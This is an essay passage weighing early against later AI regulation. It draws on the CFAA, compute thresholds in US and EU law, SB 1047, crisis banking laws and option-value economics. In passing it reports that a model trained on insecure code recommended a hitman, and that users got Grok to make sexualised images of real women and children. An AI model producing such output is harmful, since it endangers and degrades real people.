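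The difficulty was deciding what counts as authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If a website's terms of service or an employer's computer policy sets the limits, anyone who breaks them commits a federal crime. On that reading, hundreds of millions of Americans would commit one every week by sharing a password with a partner or checking social media at work. Prosecutors brought some cases of this kind. The Supreme Court ended much of the uncertainty in June 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held, by six votes to three, that people do not violate the Act when they obtain information they are entitled to see and use it for a forbidden purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) quotes the Court's objection that the government's reading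 would have criminalised "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

In 1996 the public had been using the web for only a few years, so Congress may have had trouble foreseeing what websites would put in their terms of service. But offices had long been full of computers, and anyone drafting the law could have asked, without a better forecast, whether the wording made it a crime for an employee to send a personal email. The courts took 25 years to correct that mistake, about twice as long as diplomats took to write a clearer ban on partial-orbit missiles. So rules can be badly drafted and slow to change even when the technology is well understood.

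### How often do early rules fail?

These cases can't show how often early rules fail. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* chose its examples to illustrate how rules go wrong, and it acknowledges that it makes no detailed comparison with rules about other subjects. Winter and Bullock also observe that the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight than the Audio Home Recording Act does, but that comparison covers only one case where restraint worked and one where a rule failed. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would need a list of early rules compiled without knowing how they turned out, and a similar list of later ones. The rules that worked would be hard to find, since people rarely sue over them or write articles about them.

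Two of the Outer Space Treaty's rules about the Moon have held up well. Article IV bans nuclear weapons there as well as in orbit, and Article II bars states from claiming any part of the Moon. Governments agreed to these rules two years before anyone walked on the Moon. According to The Space Review, NASA was already working out how its astronauts might inspect another country's lunar base. In almost 60 years, no state has annexed lunar territory or placed weapons there.

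The rule has not faced a hard test, because no government has had a strong military reason to arm the Moon. But the treaty constrained one proposal closer to Earth. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning a missile defence system that would keep nuclear weapons in orbit, and the State Department concluded that the treaty forbade it. The Joint Chiefs had earlier wanted wording that would have allowed such a system.

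The lunar ban also required very little foresight. It applies however a state gets to the Moon, and nobody has to measure anything to know whether a state has claimed it. AI laws have mostly relied on a set number of computing operations, which is much more exposed to technological change.

### Compute thresholds

The United States had tried a rule of this sort before. In 1991 it restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and officials kept raising the limit, to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and eventually 85,000 million in 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine was no longer a good measure of what a foreign government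 could do. The controls still relied on that measure until 2006.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes this as the first compute threshold for AI in force anywhere. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set its threshold at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents.

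Training compute was a reasonable choice. Researchers had found that models' prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training computation increases. Models that make fewer errors also tend to be more capable, though their abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. A developer can estimate the computation a model will need before training starts, and an official can check the total afterwards. Very large training runs cost millions of dollars, so the rule doesn't affect students and small companies.

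However, the same amount of computation yields more ability over time, which a fixed threshold doesn't account for. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. After three years at that pace, the budget would in effect have doubled four times, and developers could get from about 6 × 10^24 operations what had taken 10^26 at the start. A model as capable as those the 2023 order was written for would then fall below even the EU's lower threshold. Meanwhile, the biggest developers were using four to five times more computation every year, so more models were also crossing the threshold. A fixed threshold could therefore miss models with worrying abilities that took little computation to train, while covering models that took more but had become ordinary.

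*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024, explains why a threshold based on computation becomes outdated faster than most. Banks generally want to grow, even though American law applies stricter rules to larger banks. AI developers try to use less computation for the same result, even without a legal reason to, because computation costs money. If regulators kept raising the threshold to follow the most advanced models, smaller companies would soon reach the same abilities below it. If regulators left it alone, they would end up regulating much of the industry.

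Reasoning models undermined a second assumption, that a model's abilities are largely settled when training ends. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better when it can take more of them. The same trained model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much computation its user pays for. A threshold on training compute does not count this later computation.

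Developers also teach models to reason in an extra stage after the main training run. Most estimates of training compute leave that stage out, but the EU counts all the computation that goes into improving a model before release. Its rule therefore covers the extra training for reasoning models, but not the extra computation they need when people use them.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens to a developer whose model crosses the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter to choose which models regulators should examine more closely. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the government may not hear about it. Both kinds of error would be much more serious if developers needed a licence to build a model above the threshold, or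 could not build one at all.

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) favors regulating AI mainly according to how people use it. It compares a large pickup truck going through a city at 10 miles per hour with a small Fiat driven at 90 by an inexperienced teenager. The Fiat is more dangerous even though the truck is more powerful. Likewise, a small model that gives medical advice may do more harm than a large one that never leaves a laboratory. This is a good argument about bias and unreliable advice, but it is less convincing for superintelligence, because people worry about what such a system could do almost anywhere, including inside the laboratory.

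President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, but California's SB 53 reused the order's 10^26 threshold later that year. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, including those that depend on the 10^25 threshold, have applied since August 2025. Legislators have evidently kept using compute because they have found no other measure as easy to check before a model exists.

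### SB 1047 and the price of DeepSeek's model

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 with a definition of covered models based on computation. The final version added a cost threshold, so a new model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Since a model had to pass both tests, the dollar figure could only reduce the bill's coverage, and would reduce it further whenever computing became cheaper.

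Whether DeepSeek's model cost less than $6 million depends on which expenses one includes. The company calculated that the final training of V3, the base model for R1, took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia chips, which came to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This left out earlier experiments, salaries, and the additional training that turned V3 into R1. Setting up a rival to DeepSeek would have cost far more than $6 million.

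DeepSeek's figure and SB 1047's cutoff measure nearly the same thing, though. The bill also counted only the computing used to train a model, at roughly what it would cost to rent, and left out salaries and abandoned experiments. DeepSeek's figure was about one-eighteenth of the cutoff.

Newsom had anticipated the problem when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, four months before R1 came out. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

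R1 confirmed that a cheap model could be highly capable, but it did not prove that SB 1047 would have missed a catastrophe. The bill was meant to prevent harms such as mass casualties, and nobody has shown that R1 could cause harm on that scale. The bill would still have covered the most expensive models, where new dangers would probably appear first. Its weakness was that if a dangerous ability appeared in a $200 million model one year and a $10 million model the next, California would have had some warning but no authority over the second developer.

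### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by use, which is close to what Frazier and Reddie recommend. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems for purposes such as hiring, education and policing. Most other systems faced few obligations or none.

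This approach assumed that a developer could say what its system was for, which was no longer true of general-purpose chatbots. The same model could write a job application for one person and screen applicants for an employer. Legislators responded by adding the separate rules for general-purpose models that Leicht describes. The original categories still made some sense, because an employer who screens applicants with a chatbot is still making hiring decisions. But it was much harder to say which of the companies building and using a system should be responsible for what.

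The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were set to apply in stages. Most of those for high-risk systems were due on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply this December.

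This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the objection's fourth premise, because the law was not locked in and legislators could suspend its rules at the last minute. The EU needed agreement between its parliament and its member governments, yet it changed the law within two years, before the most expensive parts had taken effect.

The postponement changed the dates but kept the 2021 practice of sorting systems by use, so a company preparing for 2027 still has to work out which categories apply to it. The EU delayed the duties because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late and European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China, not because it had learned that automated hiring was safe. Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which Winter and Bullock cite, had urged the EU to concentrate on closing that gap. The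 episode is evidence that governments can change an early rule, but not that they will change it when they discover a mistake.

Who is harmed by the mistake may matter more. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, with a definition so loose that it covered many ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance and would have come close to banning most new models. The legislature soon replaced it. Officials repeatedly raised the supercomputer limit while American manufacturers were losing sales abroad. In both cases, as with the AI Act, an organised industry stood to gain from a quick change. The people at risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act were scattered and mostly unaware of the risk, and they waited 25 years for a change. Record companies had good reason to want the hard-drive gap in the Audio Home Recording Act closed, but it has stayed open because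 manufacturers and music listeners benefited from it.

These are only a few cases, and most became well known because something went wrong. Still, they suggest that rules that cost AI companies a great deal may be the easiest to weaken, while gaps that benefit those companies may last much longer. This danger differs from the one Ball describes, in which teachers' unions and other groups keep an AI regulator in place after its original purpose has gone.

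## Are rules made under pressure worse?

The knowledge objection compares an early rule with a later, better-informed one. The main reply is that the later rule may not be better informed. If governments decide nothing in advance, they may end up legislating in the weeks after a disaster involving AI, when they understand little more than they do today and have much less time to think. Ball's own forecast of AI policy made under pressure makes this more plausible.

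The reply holds only if governments that put off a rule are likely to make it in a hurry, and if hurried rules are worse than early ones. Much of the evidence comes from American banking law, because Congress has been legislating after banking crises for almost a century.

### Legislating in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has proposed what she calls the iron law of financial regulation. In a banking crisis, people fear for their savings, newspapers demand action, and members of Congress who want to win re-election feel they have to do something before anyone really knows what went wrong. Congress therefore turns to ready-made proposals. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) describes how campaigners present their favourite policy as the solution to whatever crisis comes along, and legislators accept it because they can pass it quickly.

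One of Romano's main examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals and bankruptcies at several large companies. It required independent audit committees, restricted the other services that auditors could provide, and made companies certify their internal financial controls. Reformers had promoted these ideas for some time. She argues that the research available in 2002 gave little reason to think they would improve companies' performance or prevent failed audits.

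The resulting laws are hard to remove, because a repeal has to get through the same committees, chambers and president's office as the original bill. Congress took eight years to exempt just the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements. Large firms may also lose interest in repeal once they have paid to comply, since the expense keeps out smaller competitors. Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, said in an interview that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business".

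Legislators who know how little they understand could leave the details to agencies, which have more time. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the global financial crisis, called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies. Romano doubts that Congress did this to gather information, because it set deadlines that nobody could have met. Agencies had missed 104 of them by the Act's first anniversary. She thinks legislators more likely wanted to be seen to act while leaving the agencies to take the blame for any failure.

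If lawmakers in a crisis reach for ready-made solutions, a rushed rule can easily contain the same untested assumptions as an early one, because the proposal behind it was written before the crisis. AI law already has provisions they could reuse. California's SB 53 took its compute threshold from Biden's executive order on AI, and a legislature with only a week to act would probably have borrowed more.

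### What crisis laws contain

*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) tests part of the theory on 25 banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. The laws come from a list of the most important ones compiled by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures Americans' bank deposits. Ten count as crisis laws because Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. The period included three crises: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings and loan crisis (1984–91) and the global financial crisis (2007–10).

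The crisis laws came in clusters that were very unlikely to be due to chance, while the timing of the other 15 looked random. Romano measured how strict the laws were by counting words that oblige or forbid, such as "shall", "must" and "may not". The crisis laws contained 1,220 of these words on average, compared with 339 in the others.

Romano also counted words that introduce conditions, such as "if", "unless" and "except". This measure of complexity comes from software engineering, where each condition adds possible paths through a program. A law with many conditions is similarly hard to follow, and its drafters are more likely to make a mistake. The crisis laws averaged 612 of these words and the others 218. Both differences were statistically significant, and she found no sign that they came from a general trend in how Congress drafts laws.

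The crisis laws scored nearly twice as high as the others on a measure of how much each law left to agencies, but there were too few laws to rule out chance. So there is no firm evidence that Congress makes up for its ignorance in a crisis by delegating more.

Romano then counted the same words in banking agencies' regulations. Words that oblige or forbid increased by about 12% a year during and after the Depression and by about 11% a year around the global financial crisis, but by only 2.4% a year around the savings and loan crisis. Agencies also added rules quickly without a crisis. From 1961 to 1976 the count grew by about 10% a year, although Congress passed only one major banking law in that time.

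### How Congress passed them

A second study of the same 25 laws, Romano's *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2025), looked at how Congress passed them. Committees held hearings on the bills behind four of the ten crisis laws and about two-thirds of the others, though these figures come from a September 2025 draft and may change. This is weak evidence that crises make hearings less likely, because hearings were becoming less common anyway and more of the crisis laws came late in the period. Romano tried to separate the effect of crises from this trend and could not.

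The evidence on debate is stronger. Before the House of Representatives takes up a major bill, it usually adopts a special rule that sets which amendments members may propose. The House restricted amendments on seven of the nine crisis bills that had a special rule, but on only one of the nine other bills that had one. The two crisis bills without restrictions date from the 1930s, when House leaders seldom restricted amendments. Even after Romano allowed for the growing use of restrictions over the decades, crisis bills were more likely to face them.

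Most House members of one party voted against most members of the other on five of nine crisis laws, but on none of the 14 other laws in the comparison.

These findings support one claim in the reply, that people deliberate less in a crisis. Outside experts can point out a bill's mistakes at a hearing, and members can correct them on the floor if they are allowed to propose amendments. In a crisis, Congress was less likely to allow floor amendments, and perhaps less likely to hold hearings, even though the laws it passed were stricter and more complicated.

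### Is more regulation worse regulation?

Neither study measures the quality of the laws. Romano acknowledges that no generally accepted measure of it exists, so she infers it from procedure. She also accepts that a country with very large and interconnected banks may need complicated regulation, and that rules which make a crisis less likely are worth having if they don't cost too much. A law with 1,220 commands may simply address a bigger problem than a law with 339.

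In *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?”*, the economist Francesco Trebbi (2024) found the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. To show that crisis laws contain badly chosen provisions, a researcher would have to work out what well-chosen ones would have looked like, which Romano does not attempt. Trebbi also pointed out that people learn from crises, so if a bank's collapse reveals a danger nobody had noticed, a long and complicated law may be a sensible response.

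This objection matters for AI because the reply assumes that a government in a crisis will know hardly more than it did before. Sometimes it will know much more, because an accident can quickly settle a question that experts have debated for years.

Trebbi was also sceptical about counting words. He compared the counts with an index he had helped develop, which measures what companies spend on complying with regulation. Congress loosened the regulation of oil and gas companies in 2005, and the Obama administration tightened it after the BP oil spill in 2010. The word counts did not distinguish the loosening from the tightening. Romano had conceded that this might happen, since a legislature can grant a sweeping new power in a sentence but may need pages to remove old duties one by one. But she cites research that found a positive correlation between word counts and a compliance-cost index.

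Three crises are also very little evidence for an "iron law." Trebbi noted that including currency and inflation crises raises the count to 12 over roughly the same century, and that these crises covered about one year in three. Under that broader definition, it is hard to tell which laws a crisis caused.

The savings and loan crisis, one of the three crises Romano studied, hardly fits the pattern. More than 2,000 institutions failed, compared with fewer than 500 in the global financial crisis, and Congress passed six important laws, more than in the other two crises combined. Yet regulation grew slowly. Romano could only speculate about why in the 2024 study, but in the later draft she attributes much of it to politics. Newspapers paid less attention to the banks, and a Democratic Congress needed a Republican president's agreement for all but the last of the six laws. Democrats controlled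 both Congress and the presidency when Congress passed the big banking laws of the 1930s and the Dodd-Frank Act. A crisis apparently produces a sweeping law only when a united majority can pass it, so a divided government might respond quite modestly to an AI disaster.

### When the public can win

Romano treats the crisis as the source of the trouble. The legal scholar John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, sees it as the only time when investors have much chance of getting a law that protects them. Investors rarely organise because there are so many of them, each with a small stake. Banks are few, rich and well organised, and in ordinary times they usually get their way. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to take up the investors' cause and organise them. After the crisis the public loses interest, and the banks regain their influence. Regulators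 then apply the new law less and less firmly, and eventually Congress weakens it. Coffee calls this cycle the regulatory sine curve.

He thinks protection against systemic risk, the danger that one failure will bring down the whole system, has the fewest defenders. Even pension funds and unions, which normally speak for investors, may side with the banks on this, because stricter limits can reduce lending and employment.

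Coffee accepts that crisis laws often contain mistakes, but he says that Congress and regulators usually correct them quickly once the industry recovers its influence. He worries that the useful parts disappear too. Romano's examples of slow repeal count against his claim that mistakes are corrected quickly. She also argues that her data contradict the sine curve, since the number of restrictive words in banking regulations fell only briefly over the century. The largest dip came in the late 1990s, and within three years of its low point the count had passed its earlier peak. But Coffee's argument is partly about enforcement. An agency can stop enforcing a regulation without deleting any of its text, so a rising word count is compatible with much of what he describes.

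A more serious difficulty is that the industry may keep its influence during a crisis. Mahoney (2015) argued in *Paul G. Mahoney Testimony*, a statement to Congress, that when politicians describe regulation as a punishment, large firms can accept it in public with a show of shame while working privately to make it costlier for smaller competitors. He thought Dodd-Frank fit this pattern, and Blankfein's remark about the moat suggests that at least one large bank saw the advantage.

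Coffee's account applies fairly easily to AI. A few companies would bear the cost of strict rules for superintelligence, while the benefit would be spread over everyone, including people not yet born. If he is right, legislatures in calm years will tend to pass either nothing or rules the companies can accept. SB 1047's dollar cutoff was probably a concession of this kind. This weakens the case for acting early, because legislatures may not be able to pass the careful early rule that the reply depends on.

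But waiting for a crisis to make good rules possible is reasonable only if people can recover from it. American banking has recovered from every crisis so far, though nobody can promise that people would recover from one involving superintelligence.

### Constitutions

Ball said the change AI will bring is like the writing of a new constitution, and constitutions have the same problem with timing. In a 1995 lecture, *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Jon Elster observed that countries almost always write new constitutions after a crisis. He listed eight kinds of occasion, including economic crisis, revolution, defeat in war, and the collapse of a regime or the fear of it. His clearest exception was Sweden, which adopted a constitution in 1974 in undramatic circumstances after almost two decades of preparation.

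These are poor conditions for drafting a document that is supposed to last for generations. Horowitz, in *Constitution-Making*, notes that the drafters have usually never done this work before and that the wish to avoid repeating a recent bad experience strongly influences them. After a long conflict, they may also distrust one another.

Constitutions written under pressure have had very mixed results. Germany wrote one after each world war. The first lasted 14 years before Hitler came to power, while the second is still in force. Americans wrote theirs in 1787 because many believed the country was badly governed, although Elster points out that the economy was doing well. Since countries rarely write constitutions in calm periods, nobody can say whether they would write better ones then.

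The pattern makes the first half of the reply more believable. People seem to put off major decisions about how to govern themselves until events force them, even when existing arrangements have obvious faults.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

A recent AI rule followed a scandal almost as quickly as an American banking law did. When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus amendment to the AI Act in November 2025, it did not include a ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Around the new year, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce very large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and of some children. The European Parliament and the member governments then added a ban to the amendment, which took effect in July 2026. The ban has applied since December 2 and also covers AI-generated images of child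 sexual abuse, according to the Commission's announcement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

Seven months is very fast for the EU, which took more than three years to pass the AI Act. But legislators already knew about the problem. The first widely known app of this kind appeared in 2019, and a 2024 EU directive had already required member states to criminalize creating and publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The Grok scandal mainly gave politicians a reason to act. In this respect the ban fits Coffee's account better than Romano's, since the victims were scattered and had no lobby until the scandal.

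The narrow scope also limited the harm a mistake could do. If the wording is wrong, some harmless image software may leave the European market, or some harmful apps may stay on it, until legislators amend the law.

Even so, a narrow rule can be hard to draft. Grok, which caused the scandal, is a general-purpose chatbot, so a ban limited to apps built to undress people would miss it. A ban on anything that can produce such images would cover a lot of ordinary software, unless lawmakers also specified how much a developer must do to prevent them. The actual ban has applied for only a few days, so it is too soon to know how well it handles this problem.

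Speed probably did little harm here, partly because the rule was narrow, but also because people already understood the injury and almost nobody wanted to defend the product. A hurried rule about superintelligence could be just as short and still go badly wrong, because its drafters would be guessing at the danger.

### Early rules against hasty ones

The reply depends on a comparison between early rules and hasty ones, which no study appears to have made. Romano compares hurried laws with unhurried ones, but both kinds dealt with a familiar business, so her unhurried laws were not early in the relevant sense. When Congress passed the Bank Holding Company Act in 1956, for example, federal agencies had been regulating banks for four decades. The Audio Home Recording Act was an early rule that went wrong, but nobody ever wrote a law about digital tape in a panic, so there is no hasty rule to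 compare it with.

A proper test would compare rules made early with rules made in haste, using similar technologies and choosing the rules without regard to how they turned out. It would also need a better measure of quality than a word count, such as the share of provisions that legislators later removed for not working. Without such a test, one can only compare the information available to early and hasty drafters.

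People who write a rule early have time to hold hearings and accept corrections, but they have not yet seen the technology do any damage. Those who write one hastily after something goes wrong have real knowledge, as Trebbi says, but it may cover only one danger among several. If somebody used an AI system to make a dangerous virus, legislators would learn a lot about biological misuse and almost nothing about whether a much more capable system would obey its operators.

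A rule can also be both early and hasty. A disaster caused by an AI system in 2027 might lead governments to adopt lasting rules for superintelligence before it exists. The drafters would have less time than the first group and little relevant evidence. Under Ball's forecast, this is more likely than a crisis that comes only after superintelligence has arrived.

It is less clear that an early rule would prevent this. When the global financial crisis began, federal banking regulations already contained more than 29,000 words that oblige or forbid, and Congress still passed Dodd-Frank. A government that already had an AI law would face the same demand to do something after a disaster. Romano finds that crisis laws are largely made from proposals already in circulation, so earlier work could improve those proposals. A bill that engineers and lawyers had spent two years criticising would be safer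 to pass in a hurry than one that nobody outside a campaign group had read. Legislators could get that benefit by having the bill drafted and criticised early, even if they enacted it later.

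## When is it better to wait than to decide now?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting for information, mostly in connection with land and pollution. Their main idea is option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a paper about whether to build on natural land.

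Suppose the owner of a valley can build on it this year or leave it alone and decide next year. Building is permanent. By next year the owner will know how much people value the valley in its wild state. Having buildings there from then on will bring a net gain of 100 if people value the wild valley little, and a net loss of 80 if they value it highly. The two outcomes are equally likely, so building this year gives an average gain of 10 from next year on. An owner who waits can build only if people value the wild valley little, which gives an average gain of half of 100, or 50. The owner should therefore build this year only if the extra year of having buildings brings in more than 40.

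Fisher (1997) restated the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In his two-period model,

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve]),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the result of picking whichever choice looks better on average beforehand. The difference can't be negative, because someone who has the news can always ignore it. It also has nothing to do with a fear of risk. But Fisher points out that waiting has this value only if news will arrive in the meantime and the owner will still be free to act on it.

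The knowledge objection has the same structure, with a permanent rule in place of the buildings. The answer to Ball's question about continual learning could be worth waiting for, since it would change what the rule should be.

### Rules and technologies can both be irreversible

Waiting to write a rule doesn't preserve every option, though, because companies keep building AI in the meantime and some of what they do is permanent. Nobody can recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it. In Arrow and Fisher's case, the developers were about to do something irreversible, so the argument favoured restricting them.

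Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) puts both kinds of irreversibility into one model. In the model, a government can pay $2 billion now to end a source of pollution, or wait ten years and pay only if the damage turns out to be severe. It can't get the money back, and the pollution takes decades to clear. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability.

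Acting now gains $0.5 billion compared with never acting, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion in policy costs, because there is an even chance that the government will never have to pay them. The delay causes $1.24 billion of extra damage, so waiting is better than acting now by about $87 million.

Small changes reverse the result. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage from delay rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act now. It should also act now if it could recover more than about 75% of the policy's cost by repealing it after ten years.

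Greater uncertainty made waiting more attractive in Pindyck's model. When he widened the possible damage to $0 or $40 a ton and kept the average at $20, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. A government that waits will still adopt the policy if the damage is severe, so it gains by avoiding a useless policy if the damage is mild. This counts against the common argument that deep uncertainty about superintelligence is in itself a reason to act early. But Pindyck's government can still stop the pollution after ten years, while a government that got bad news about superintelligence might be too late to act on it.

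### A worked example

These models assume a government that waits will decide calmly once it has the new information. But it may have to rush the decision, and a hypothetical example shows how much this matters.

A rule that fits is worth 100. An ill-fitting rule, or no rule, is worth 0. A rule has a 50% chance of fitting if the government sets it now, 80% if the government sets it later at leisure, and 30% if the government sets it later in haste. Let q be the chance that a government that waits will have leisure. Waiting is then worth

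80q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 50q.

Setting a permanent rule now is worth 50, so waiting is better when q is above 0.4. That threshold depends only on the three chances of fit. It would be the same if an ill-fitting rule did harm, as long as the harm was equal no matter when the government adopted the rule.

Now suppose the early rule isn't permanent. If the government later has leisure (probability q), it can replace an ill-fitting rule with probability r, though replacing it subtracts 10 from the value. The replacement has an 80% chance of fitting, so it is worth 80 − 10 = 70. The early rule fits badly half the time, so the chance to replace it adds 0.5 × q × r × 70 = 35rq to its value, for a total of 50 + 35rq.

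| Chance of leisure later (q) | Value of waiting | Value of a permanent rule now | A revisable rule now beats waiting if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 50 | any value of r |
| 0.4 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 50 | 0.86 |

If the government were certain to be able to replace a bad rule, it should act early even with guaranteed leisure later (85 against 80), because it might get the rule right the first time and would lose little by trying again. Whether to wait therefore depends not only on the early rule's 50% failure rate but also on how likely the government is to have leisure later and how easily it can revise an early rule.

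People can disagree about both q and r. If Ball is right that governments will face one urgent discovery after another, q is low. The evidence on r is mixed. The EU postponed parts of its AI Act within two years, but the Supreme Court didn't narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act until 2021, 25 years after Congress rewrote its key passage. For a decision about which goals powerful AI systems enforce indefinitely, r could be close to zero, and then only q matters.

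The example also assumes that hasty rules fit less often than early ones, which no study has tested directly. If both had a 50% chance of fitting, waiting would never be worse than a permanent early rule, and a revisable early rule would be better than waiting only if r were above 0.86, whatever the value of q.

The comparison also leaves out a benefit of acting early. A rule that fits from the start protects people while the other government is still waiting. If that protection were worth an extra 20, a permanent early rule would be worth 60, and waiting would be better only when q was above 0.6.

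The example treats q as fixed, but an early rule could change it. A rule that slowed development would give the government more time later. Suppose r is 0.4. If q is 0.6 either way, the early rule is worth 58.4 and waiting is worth 60. If the early rule raises q to 0.8, the rule is worth 61.2 and is the better choice. The example also doesn't allow for the harm an early rule could do if a government in a panic replaced a good rule with something worse.

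### Slow adoption while the damage is uncertain

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology when nobody knows whether it will prove harmful. In its model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may reveal harmful uses of the new technology. Industries that have switched by then suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of them can't switch back.

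In the version behind their numerical example, an industry should switch once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

N and O are what the industry produces with the new and old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The bracket is the loss if a disaster traps the industry. It combines two things, the old output the industry can no longer return to and the continuing damage, which is δ times the industry's output. Dividing by ρ − g, the interest rate minus the technology's growth rate, turns a growing yearly amount into a present value. The loss is weighted by its probability, which depends on μ, the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, λ, the rate at which it would arrive, and η, the chance of being trapped.

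As years pass without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come (μ) falls and the gain from switching to the new technology grows, so the least dangerous industries switch first and the others follow. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. They assume that it would trap half the industries using the new technology and cause damage of between one and five times output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has dropped to about 8%.

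With an interest rate of 4% and the old technology improving at 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves at 3.8%. The formula implies that the first industries switch after about 18 years in the slower case and about 9 in the faster one, so the faster-improving technology starts spreading earlier but finishes later.

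This happens because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little of them. The result depends on damage being larger than output. In industries where damage is smaller than output, faster growth should speed up adoption.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until enough time has passed. Option value here therefore supports making a rule early, so that society can delay using the technology. If the government delayed the rule instead, companies would go ahead and adopt the technology, and society would lose the option to wait.

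But such a ban requires the government to know roughly which industries are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume that it does, and point to the list of high-risk uses in the proposal for the EU's AI Act. They also admit a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the quantities in their formula. The knowledge objection therefore still applies to the details of the ban, though less to the case for having one.

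For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. They note that early use might teach people more. If it does, holding the technology back also slows learning.

### Learning by building and learning by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by building and by waiting. People learn by building when they scale a technology up and see what it does. Nobody predicted that training a model on insecure code would lead it to recommend a hitman, and researchers found out by training one. Waiting can also reveal things without further building, such as a side effect that takes years to appear. Building is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits.

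Ball's advice to wait before making rules is mostly advice to learn by building, since companies would keep scaling up while the government watched.

In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and the benefit or harm grows as a company scales it up. The company chooses a scale in each period and can never reduce it. It knows at least as much as the regulator about whether the technology is good. It also wants to scale up more than is best for society, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it collects an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company will discover or exactly how keen it is to scale up.

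The regulator could use taxes, subsidies, bans or some mixture. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best for society when the company's information and motives are as unhelpful as they could be. They find that this is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given only what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. Below the limit, the company pays no tax and does as it likes. The regulator adjusts the limit as it learns.

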